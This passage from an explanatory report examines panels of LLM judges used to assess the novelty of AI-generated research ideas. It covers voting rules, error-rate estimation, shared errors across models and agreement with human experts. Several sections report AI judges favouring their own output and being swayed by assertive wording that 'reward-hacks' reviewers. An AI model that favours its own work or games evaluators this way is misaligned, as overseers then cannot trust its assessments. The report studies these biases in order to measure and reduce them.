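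The gain from weighting is often small. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee of five in which three members are right 80% of the time and two are right 65% of the time, with a base rate of 60%. A simple majority is right in 89.0% of cases. Dropping the two weaker members raises this to 89.6%, while giving each of them half a vote raises it to 90.2%. This ordering is consistent with *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which found that a small set of labels is usually better used to calibrate the whole panel than to remove its least accurate members.

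One weight per judge is too crude for novelty judges, because a judge's "novel" and "not novel" votes can differ in value. Bayes' rule gives each vote its own weight, ln(s/f) for "novel" and ln((1 − s)/(1 − f)) for "not novel". But GPT-5.4 passed none of the generated ideas, so its estimated f is zero and its "novel" vote would have infinite weight. That vote could overrule any number of other judges, even though the true f is surely not exactly zero.

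Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when judges' true abilities have to be estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of abilities. For small samples, they propose giving each judge the weight r − ½, where r is its observed accuracy. This weight is always finite, but it gives an outstanding judge too little influence.

Weighting has done little for actual LLM panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) weighted nine models by their accuracy on labelled examples. On one dataset this raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and on three others it changed nothing. The weighting formulas assume that judges err independently, but these judges made many of the same mistakes.

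### Estimating error rates without an answer key

All of these rules require the judges' pass rates, which are hard to measure when nobody has labelled the findings. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the same difficulty in patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the true one is unknown. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out their method for language models. Applied to novelty, it works as follows:

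1. Start with a provisional probability that each finding is novel, such as its share of "novel" votes.
2. Treat these probabilities as labels, and estimate the base rate and each judge's s and f from them.
3. Use the new rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each finding is novel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This can work because, if the judges err independently, only a finding's true status can make their votes agree more often than chance. A judge that often disagrees with the others therefore gets higher estimated error rates and less influence. The votes alone don't determine which of the two groups of findings is the novel one, so *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* labels the groups in whichever way better matches the majority votes.

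The method needs at least three judges. Three judges' votes can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The method has seven unknowns (the base rate and two pass rates for each judge), so no numbers are left over to test whether the judges are independent.

If the judges' errors are not independent, the Dawid–Skene estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose all three judges rely on one literature search, which misses the earlier paper for 30% of familiar findings, and they vote "novel" whenever the search finds no earlier paper. Among 1,000 candidates with 100 novel ones, 370 get three "novel" votes and 630 get none. The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that all three judges are perfect and that 37% of the candidates are novel. But 270 of the 370 are false positives, with the same votes as the 100 novel findings. Kohli's results are consistent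 with this concern. The method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset, and its largest gain on the other three was 0.8 points.

A few labels help more. The share V of "novel" votes that a judge casts must equal ps + (1 − p)f, so a developer who knows s and f can solve for the base rate:

p = (V − f)/(s − f).

A judge from the example votes "novel" on 35% of candidates, which implies that (0.35 − 0.30)/0.50 = 10% of them are novel. Jain and colleagues fitted an equation like this to all their judges and generating models at once. Their estimates of a generating model's quality were off by at most 15.8 percentage points without human labels, and by at most 1.2 points with human labels for the output of five models. They had to assume that a judge's error rates stay the same across generating models, but the prompt experiments on novelty give some reason to doubt this.

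The labelled sample must also be large enough to estimate each judge's error rate precisely. If a judge calls 30% of 50 familiar findings novel, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. If the true rate were 17% for all three judges, about 92% of the unanimous "novel" verdicts in the example would be right, compared with only about 42% if it were 43%. With 500 familiar findings and the same observed rate of 30%, the plausible range for the share of correct verdicts narrows to between 59% and 76%.

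## Which mistakes does a mixed panel cancel, and which does it share?

A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the judges don't make it. Developers therefore mix models from different companies, hoping they will have different weaknesses. This works well for some kinds of error and hardly at all for others.

### The case for a mixed jury

The argument for mixed panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Developers at the time commonly used a single large model, such as GPT-4, as the judge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues instead used a panel of smaller models from separate families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost and showed less bias towards its members' own output.

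A more recent success comes from medicine, where researchers reviewing the evidence on a treatment may have to read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, gave this task to GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models checked 66,622 papers from 28 reviews against each review's inclusion criteria. A program turned their answers into scores, averaged them across the models and ranked the papers.

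With this ranking, reviewers could in theory find 95% of the relevant studies with 61% less reading in reviews of treatments and 68% less in reviews of diagnostic tests. The best single model, Gemini, would have cut reading by 48% and 53%, respectively. Letting the models read one another's answers and reconsider made their scores more alike, and averaging the revised scores saved less reading than averaging the original ones. This supports the usual practice of keeping judges apart until they have voted.

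Akinseloyin and colleagues call their method majority voting, but it averages the judges' scores. Suppose three judges score a paper 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, and the cutoff is 0.5. The paper passes with an average of 0.6, but a majority vote would reject it two to one. If all three models score every paper too high by the same amount, a ranking of the papers stays the same, but a yes-or-no vote on novelty passes more old findings.

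### A model's preference for its own work

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output, is the bias that a mixed panel is best placed to dilute. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes a test. They recorded how often each judge wrongly said that failing code had passed, then divided the judge's error rate on its own code by its error rate on code from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

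GPT-5's ratio was 20, while most other judges had ratios below 2. GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 judges, so it seldom made this mistake about other models' code, and that small denominator makes the ratio large. Difficulty does not explain all of GPT-5's high ratio, which stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands that Pombal and colleagues compared.

When five judges from different families, including GPT-5, voted, the majority's ratio for GPT-5's code was 4.2. The vote removed much of the bias, but not all. Part of the remaining bias came from mistakes the judges shared. On tests that every generating model had failed, their wrong "pass" verdicts coincided more often than they would by chance.

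A majority vote dilutes self-preference. In the running example, three independent judges each pass 30% of familiar findings. Suppose one of them wrote the findings and passes 60% of the familiar ones. Its vote matters only when the other two disagree, which happens 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The panel's false-positive rate therefore rises by 0.42 × 30 = 12.6 percentage points, from 21.6% to 34.2%. If that judge worked alone, the rate would rise by the full 30 points.

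This protection depends on the other judges not sharing the same preference. GPT-5 also favoured code from another OpenAI model, with a ratio of 12. In the ShadowMiner project, GLM-4.7 wrote the hypotheses, and two of the three judges, GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.1, belonged to the same family. If those two both favoured GLM-4.7's hypotheses, they could outvote the third judge, GPT-5 mini. There is no sign that they did. When Choi had OpenAI's o3 relabel the 103 hypotheses, it labelled 78 as new, compared with the panel's 74.

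Researchers disagree about how large self-preference is in general. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. A judge that struggles with a question makes more mistakes about any answer to it, which can look like favouritism when the answer is its own. After correcting for this, half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained.

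Hiding the generating model's name is easy but seems to achieve little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names weakened this preference by only about 8%, so the judges apparently favor something in the text itself.

None of these experiments tested novelty, but there is another reason to expect mistakes when models judge it. A model may propose an old idea as new because it did not recall the earlier paper, and it would then probably fail to recall the paper again as a judge. A judge from another company may know the paper, but the other judges can still outvote it.

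### Three votes from one model

Calling one model repeatedly doesn't add knowledge from outside that model. Suppose a model recognises an old finding's source in 20% of calls. A majority of three independent calls will recognise it 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), so the vote misses the source more often than a single call does.

Choi's report shows that a unanimous vote from one model can mean little. To test ShadowMiner's predictions, Choi had it generate 103 hypotheses from papers published before 2026, then searched later papers for the same ideas. For each candidate match, Choi asked o3 three times whether the paper took the same core approach to the same problem. A novelty judge answers much the same question about earlier papers.

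The model o3 matched 40 hypotheses to a later paper by majority vote over three calls, and 33 of those matches were unanimous. Choi then asked gpt-5 about the same 40 pairs, also three times each.

| o3's three votes | Pairs | gpt-5 agreed | gpt-5 rejected the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "match" | 33 | 18 | 15 |
| Two "match", one "no match" | 7 | 0 | 7 |

On each of the 15 disputed unanimous matches, one of the two models must be wrong. Without human labels we can't tell which, but o3's three identical votes don't settle the question. If gpt-5 also had to confirm each match, the share of hypotheses counted as later appearing in print would fall from 39% to 17%. Both models come from OpenAI, so even models from the same company can disagree this much.

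In Choi's separate check of the panel's novelty labels, o3 agreed with 66 of the panel's 74 "new" labels but only 2 of its 26 "exists" labels. o3 labeled 78 of the 103 hypotheses new, so it would have agreed with about 56 of the 74 if it had assigned the same number of "new" labels at random. o3 and the panel also read the same three retrieved papers for each hypothesis, so they could agree on "new" because the search had missed the relevant paper.

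### Nine judges, two effective votes

Choi's comparison has no answer key, so it cannot show how often two models are wrong together. Kohli's study, published in May 2026, can show this for nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

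Kohli then marked each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means the two make exactly the same mistakes. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish converts this average into an effective number of votes. If k independent votes each have variance v, their average has variance v/k. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average grows to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent votes whose average would have that same variance:

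n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 9/4.13 = 2.18. If the average correlation stays the same, adding more judges cannot raise n above 1/r, or about 2.6. Three judges are worth about 1.7 votes and five are worth nearly 2, so the last four of Kohli's nine judges added only about 0.2 votes.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Given the judges' individual error rates and the difficulty of the items, the majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had erred independently. Kohli found the same pattern with other data. The table includes a second inference dataset (SNLI), a test of which explanation fits a story better (AlphaNLI), and a test of which of two chatbot answers is better (RewardBench).

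| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Expected if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Even complete agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the main task's items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. They were all wrong on the other 29 items, which would almost never happen if judges of this quality made their mistakes independently.

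Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of only the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full nine-judge panel provided. Asking judges for written reasoning, as novelty panels often do, raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

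The panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the overlap. On the many more ambiguous items, a model's "mistake" may be a defensible reading that other models share. Human judgments overlap too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three inference datasets.

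None of the four datasets tests novelty judgments, so the correlation between judges' mistakes could be different there. It might be lower if the models recall very different parts of the literature, or higher if they read the same search results. The figure of two effective votes is therefore a reason for caution about novelty panels, but it shouldn't be used as an estimate for them.

### Better than which judge?

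Kohli's study and that of Verga and colleagues compare their panels with different judges, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Verga and colleagues report that their panel beat a single large model, and Kohli describes their baseline as the average individual judge. Kohli instead compares the panel with its best member.

On Kohli's main task, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. Their majority vote reached 72.0%, which is 4.5 points above that average and about level with the best judge, so both results can hold on the same data. A vote helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best, mainly by avoiding the risk of picking a bad one. If the developer has enough labelled findings to identify the best judge, using that judge alone may work just as well, and the developer would pay for one judge instead of nine.

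A panel can also beat its best member, as one did in the medical screening study. The models in that study gave papers graded scores, which carry more information than votes, and the goal was to rank the papers. Kohli's results don't rule out a similar gain for a novelty panel that collects scores.

### The three-judge example with shared errors

In the earlier calculation, each of three independent judges passed 80% of novel findings and 30% of familiar ones, and 10% of the candidates were novel. To add shared errors, suppose that on 40% of findings all three judges cast one shared vote, perhaps because they rely on the same half-remembered paper. On the other 60%, they vote independently as before. Each judge's accuracy is unchanged, but the correlation between any two judges' votes on findings of the same kind is now 0.4, close to Kohli's average.

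Unanimity now passes a familiar finding with probability

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3³ = 0.136,

compared with 0.027 for independent judges. For 1,000 candidates, the results are:

| Rule | Novel, passed | Familiar, passed | Share of "novel" verdicts that are right | Same share with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 270 | 23% | 23% |
| Any one vote of three | 92 | 463 | 17% | 14% |
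| Majority | 86 | 225 | 28% | 32% |
| Unanimity | 63 | 123 | 34% | 68% |

The majority vote loses a little of its advantage over a single judge. A unanimous vote loses far more of it, because its false positives increase from 24 to 123. A 2–1 vote for "novel" still has an 18% chance of being right, since the judges can split only when they vote independently. The shared errors all fall in the unanimous votes, where a developer is least likely to look for them.

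Adding judges doesn't restore the strength of unanimity. If nine judges share votes in the same way and all must say "novel", only 27% of their "novel" verdicts are right, a lower percentage than with three judges. Nine independent votes are rarely unanimous, so most findings that pass do so on a common vote, which is no better than one judge's opinion. Requiring only a majority of the nine raises the figure to 36%, but a majority of nine independent judges would reach 52%.

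These figures are only illustrative, because real judges don't switch between complete agreement and complete independence. But they show that a developer can measure every judge's error rates accurately and still badly overestimate the panel's accuracy.

### Do better models make different mistakes?

Nine models are a small sample, but much larger comparisons also find shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

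Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models with a different measure, according to their summary. A developer who fills a panel with the three strongest models may get three accurate judges that fail on the same findings. The models in both studies are now old, and if the trend has continued, today's stronger models share even more of their errors.

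Kim and colleagues also show how shared errors lead to wrong verdicts. They used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The judging model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one. It often overrated models from its own company even more.

It doesn't follow that a developer should choose the most dissimilar judges. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study published in November, separate the two causes of a joint mistake. If two judges accept false claims at rates a and b, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept a false claim with probability

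ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The first term is the overlap that independent judges would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If two judges each pass 30% of familiar findings and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.36, both pass the same familiar finding 16.6% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 9.8%, so a more accurate pair of judges can be better than a more diverse one.

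Gorbett and colleagues observed this with 15 open models on five datasets. They trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

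### Finding shared errors without labels

The same study offers a way to detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge two statements separately, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they must share a mistake, even if the person checking doesn't know which statement is true. Their rate of shared error is at least the share of statement pairs on which this happens.

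When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' written answers this way, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false on three of the datasets. Contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 2% to 11% were false. The other shared errors produced no contradictions, because both models accepted the false statement and consistently rejected the true one.

A novelty panel could use the same method. The developer would ask each judge in one call whether any of the supplied papers contains the finding, and in another whether none of them does. If two judges say yes to both, they have both made an error, and the developer would know that something in the prompt or the papers confuses them. But judges that fail to recognise an old result in unfamiliar notation can answer both questions consistently and still be wrong. If the earlier paper is missing from the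 list, even correct answers to both questions don't show whether it exists. The check would catch careless errors much more readily than errors caused by missing knowledge, which are probably the larger problem for novelty.

### Findings that announce their own novelty

All the judges may also respond to the same features of a text, such as a sentence claiming that the work is new. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. ChatGPT models had scored the titles and abstracts on the assessment's four-point scale. Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a novelty claim, such as "a novel approach" and "the first evidence", and found at least one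 in 17.5% of the abstracts.

Abstracts with such a phrase had higher average scores in all four of the assessment's subject groups. The difference was largest for originality. In health and life sciences it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. Abstracts that combined several kinds of novelty claim scored higher still.

This association doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers who have done something original have good reason to say so, and ChatGPT may have recognised the originality from the rest of the abstract. Expert scores for each article could have helped separate these explanations, but the assessment had deleted them, so Kousha and Thelwall had only each department's average. Relative to that average, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably in 33 of 34 fields. This hints at an effect of the phrases,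 but it could still reflect real differences between articles from the same department.

Experiments that change the wording but keep the content are better evidence of cause. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), language models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make the novelty claims more assertive or more cautious, and five LLM reviewers scored each version. Assertive wording generally raised the scores and cautious wording generally lowered them, with some variation between models. Cautious wording had the larger effect. A panel with the same tendency would most heavily penalize researchers, or AI systems, that describe their findings modestly.

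Kousha and Thelwall describe a related experiment in which Kaneko (2026) repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using feedback from LLM reviewers to find versions that scored better. Ratings from three different models rose, although only the abstracts had changed. If one wording can raise the ratings from three models at once, a vote among them will not remove its effect.

A more promising approach is to remove the claim before the judges see it. Ye and colleagues did this by hand for CreativeMath, and another model could do it for a larger collection. But the edit should be light, because two of the six judges in Sternlicht and colleagues' study became noticeably less accurate when they saw each idea only as a short plan.

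Models can share other leanings that are unrelated to wording, such as leniency. Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which six LLMs compared each of 965 biomedical papers with five earlier ones. The models could distinguish levels of originality to some extent but were "overly lenient".

Checking novelty with a literature search can produce a similar bias. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for LLM peer reviewers, compared reviewers' statements about novelty with the papers a search retrieved. For every reviewer, human or machine, the search results supported claims that a paper was novel better than claims that it was not. Finding no close match counts as support for novelty, whereas showing that a paper is not novel requires a specific earlier paper. Adding a human to the panel would not correct this bias if the human read the same search results.

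The reviewers still differed widely in how often they called work novel. The AI system SEA did so in 83% of its statements about novelty, human reviewers in 62%, and another AI system, DeepReview, in 41%. A developer can use such differences to build a less one-sided panel, but first has to learn which judges are strict for good reason.

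## Do the judges agree with human experts?

To learn whether a judge is right to be strict or lenient, a developer needs verdicts from outside the panel, usually from experts in the field. Several teams collected such verdicts in 2026. One found that judges and experts reached opposite conclusions, while others found that judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

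### Generated questions against published ones

The opposing verdicts come from Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They tested research questions because judging a complete idea also means judging whether its method would work. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, starts from highly cited computer science papers published between January 2025 and April 2026. For each paper, language models picked out the most influential cited works, listed the gaps in those works that the paper addresses, and reconstructed the research questions behind it. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Human checkers looked at 50 of the questions and agreed that the source paper addressed the question in every case.

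Six models then read the cited works, without seeing the paper that built on them, and each wrote five questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, on whether they addressed a gap, and on non-obviousness. For non-obviousness, 0 means the next experiment any reader would propose, and 3 means a striking angle not hinted at in the cited works. A model won a comparison if its best-scoring question scored higher than the authors' question.

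GPT-5.5 did best. The table gives its non-obviousness results when the judges scored each question separately and when they saw all six together. In the last row, GPT-5.5 counts as the winner only if both judges prefer one of its questions.

| Judge | Wins, scored separately | Ties | Wins, scored together | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 48.4% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 39.2% |
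| Both required | 27.2% | 59.1% | 49.1% | 36.8% |

When the judges saw the questions together, many ties were broken, and nearly all of the difference went to GPT-5.5. Requiring both judges to agree did little to reduce this effect, because DeepSeek alone preferred a generated question in 53.3% of comparisons and Gemini agreed in about 92% of those. The requirement is also loose, since the judges count as agreeing even if they have different favourites among the five questions.

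To check these verdicts, the team gave two experts 50 of the comparisons from language processing and machine learning. For each comparison, the experts saw the authors' question and the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They used the same non-obviousness scale as the judges.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
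| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

### How much 50 comparisons can show

The first expert's preference is clear, but the second expert's is not. The second expert's choices split 28 to 19, and if each were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

The two experts agreed on 60% of the comparisons. Since both mostly chose the authors' question, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Each judge agreed with each expert on between 22% and 40% of the comparisons, only 2 to 4 points more than expected by chance given their different preferences. The study is therefore good evidence that the judges lean towards generated questions and that the experts, or at least one of them, lean the other way, but it is weak evidence about any single question because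 the experts barely agreed on which generated questions were good.

The judges' preference also comes partly from the best-of-five rule. If a judge scored all six questions at random, with no ties, one of the five generated questions would score highest five times out of six, or 83% of the time. That is close to Gemini's 79.3%, so the rule could produce a similar win rate without any bias towards generated text. It can't explain the experts' preference, because they saw only one generated question in each comparison. But an expert might have picked a different question from the five than the one a judge scored highest, so the experts may not have seen GPT-5.5's best work.

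The published questions had advantages of their own. They came from successful papers, and a model reconstructed each one from the finished paper, so the wording may reflect an answer that had already worked. Experts in the field may also have recognised some of them.

Judges don't always prefer generated text. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, Opus 4.6 picked the human idea in 86% of pairs under the longer prompt. Unlike that prompt, the RQ-Bench prompt tells judges to compare each question only with the supplied papers and to ignore everything else they know. A question can easily differ from two or three papers and still seem obvious to people in the field.

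### The complaint about narrowness

The experts said that many generated questions were narrow, more like a small change to one of the cited papers than a new direction. Text similarity did not reflect this. When Sinhahajari and colleagues used embeddings to measure how close each question was to the cited papers, the authors' questions were slightly closer than the generated ones.

So the team asked the judges directly to rate how closely each question was tied to the method, data or results of a cited paper, from 0 for a broader problem to 3 for a question about the cited paper's own contribution. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, while the least narrow of GPT-5.5's five averaged 1.17. On the 50 comparisons the experts had seen, Gemini rated the authors' question less narrow in 82% and DeepSeek in 90%. The judges could evidently recognise the narrowness, but it had not lowered their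 scores for non-obviousness.

Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness closely matches what the experts meant by obvious. The two judges' choices of the less narrow question matched the first expert's choice of the less obvious one in 72% and 76% of cases, and the second expert's in 46% and 50%. But a program that always chose the authors' question would have matched both experts more often than either judge did, in 78% of cases for the first expert and 56% for the second. The generated questions are narrow as a group, but these figures don't show that narrowness explains which ones the experts rejected.

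The team then removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt for generating questions and ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's questions became as broad as the authors', with the narrowness score falling from 1.00 to 0.47. Gemini, acting as judge, gave them lower scores for originality (1.90, down from 2.39) and non-obviousness (1.46, down from 1.81). The judge seems to have rewarded the same specific detail that the experts disliked.

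Two experts compared 50 of the new questions with the authors' questions and still preferred the authors', one in 62% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini chose the generated question in 50% of cases and the authors' in 22%, while DeepSeek was almost evenly split, choosing the generated question in 40% and the authors' in 38%. The gap between experts and judges was smaller than in the first round. The change of prompt may not be the only reason, because GPT-5.5 wrote the first-round questions.

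The experts were judging non-obviousness, which is a further requirement on top of novelty. A narrow question can still be new, perhaps because nobody thought it worth asking how a published method behaves under a particular setting. The experts' verdicts are therefore evidence against a panel whose prompt requires original or non-trivial work, as many prompts do, but much weaker evidence against a panel that only has to decide whether earlier work already contains a finding.

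### A better result on 98 ideas

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, report much closer agreement. They needed a novelty scorer to evaluate their method of generating solutions, and tested the scorer on 98 language processing ideas, half from people and half from AI. Experts had rated these ideas for novelty from 1 to 10 in an earlier study.

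Like the Idea Novelty Checker, the scorer searches for related papers and ranks them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reads the top ten and gives a score from 1 to 10. On the 91 ideas with at least two expert ratings, the scorer differed from individual experts by 1.70 points on average, about as much as the experts differed from one another (1.73).

This test is easy to pass when experts disagree a lot. Suppose the ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any two experts' ratings have correlation r. The average difference between two experts' ratings is then proportional to σ√(2(1 − r)). A program that gave every idea the average rating would differ from an expert's rating by an average of σ times the same constant. So whenever r is below 0.5, this program would be closer to the experts than they are to one another, even though it uses no information about the individual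 ideas. If r were 0.3, its average error would be about 1.46 points, less than the scorer's.

The correlations are better evidence, because a scorer that gave every idea the same score couldn't produce one. The scorer's rank correlation was 0.41 with the experts' average rating, 0.43 with each idea's lowest rating, and 0.25 with its highest. When the scorer classified ideas only as novel or not novel, it matched the experts' average verdict on 63% of them, while two individual experts matched each other on 57%. Its accuracy fell to 47% when Shen and colleagues used each idea's lowest rating as the standard.

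Shen and colleagues point out that this comparison may favour the scorer, because they compare the scorer with an average of several experts, which is steadier than one person's opinion, but compare the experts with each other one at a time. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) used the same 98 ideas with a different human standard. It repeatedly split each idea's ratings into two random groups, correlated the groups' averages, and adjusted the result to estimate how well two full groups of experts would agree. Its LLM critics fell below that standard.

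How much the averaging matters can be calculated. If any two experts correlate at r, one more expert of the same kind would correlate with the average of m experts at about

r√(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)).

In the October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, three annotators rated novelty relative to a set of retrieved papers. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.42 on average, and the LLM judge's ratings correlated with the annotators' mean at 0.68. By the formula, a fourth annotator's ratings would have correlated with that mean at about 0.54. For what the study calls global novelty, the annotators correlated with one another at only 0.14, so a fourth would have correlated with their mean at about 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the judge. The judge therefore agreed with the mean better than another annotator probably would have, though by less than the difference between the raw correlations.

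LLM judges also do well on broader ratings of research proposals. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' ratings of 50 proposals correlated with each other at 0.56, and the best three judges' ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. However, these ratings measured the proposals' quality, not their novelty.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used a similar set-up to RQ-Bench but reports a conflicting result. Two annotators chose the more original of two proposals, one generated and one from a real paper. Excluding ties, GPT-5.1 made the same choice about 72% of the time. That figure rests on only about 60 responses, and agreement can be this high simply because the annotators and GPT-5.1 both usually prefer the same source, whether generated or real.

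### A survey of 6,749 scientists

All of these studies relied on a handful of experts or a few dozen ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected far more ratings in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They extracted the scientific puzzle behind each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and its background, without seeing the hypotheses in the preprint. The scientists who wrote each preprint received five of the generated hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

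Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research (which searches the web), rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists often gave very low ones. Telling the judges to use extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points.

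The judges also rated generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the generated hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists did not rate their own hypotheses, so this part of the survey cannot show whether the judges were right. The judges leaned the same way in RQ-Bench, and no best-of-five rule inflates the gap here.

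Bao and colleagues then tested whether a judge could tell which of two generated hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. They used 5,000 pairs in which the scientist had given different ratings.

| Judge | Correct, from separate scores | Correct, comparing the pair directly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

The separate scores did worse than a coin toss, probably because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie could not match the scientist's preference. Direct comparison avoids ties, but the judges' choices changed when the team reworded the question in a logically equivalent way. The best models are now much better than these, so the percentages are an outdated measure of what judges can do.

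### Training a judge on scientists' ratings

The survey's ratings also served as training data. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to give each hypothesis a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a scientist prefers:

P(h₁ preferred to h₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. The team added a term that pushes two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

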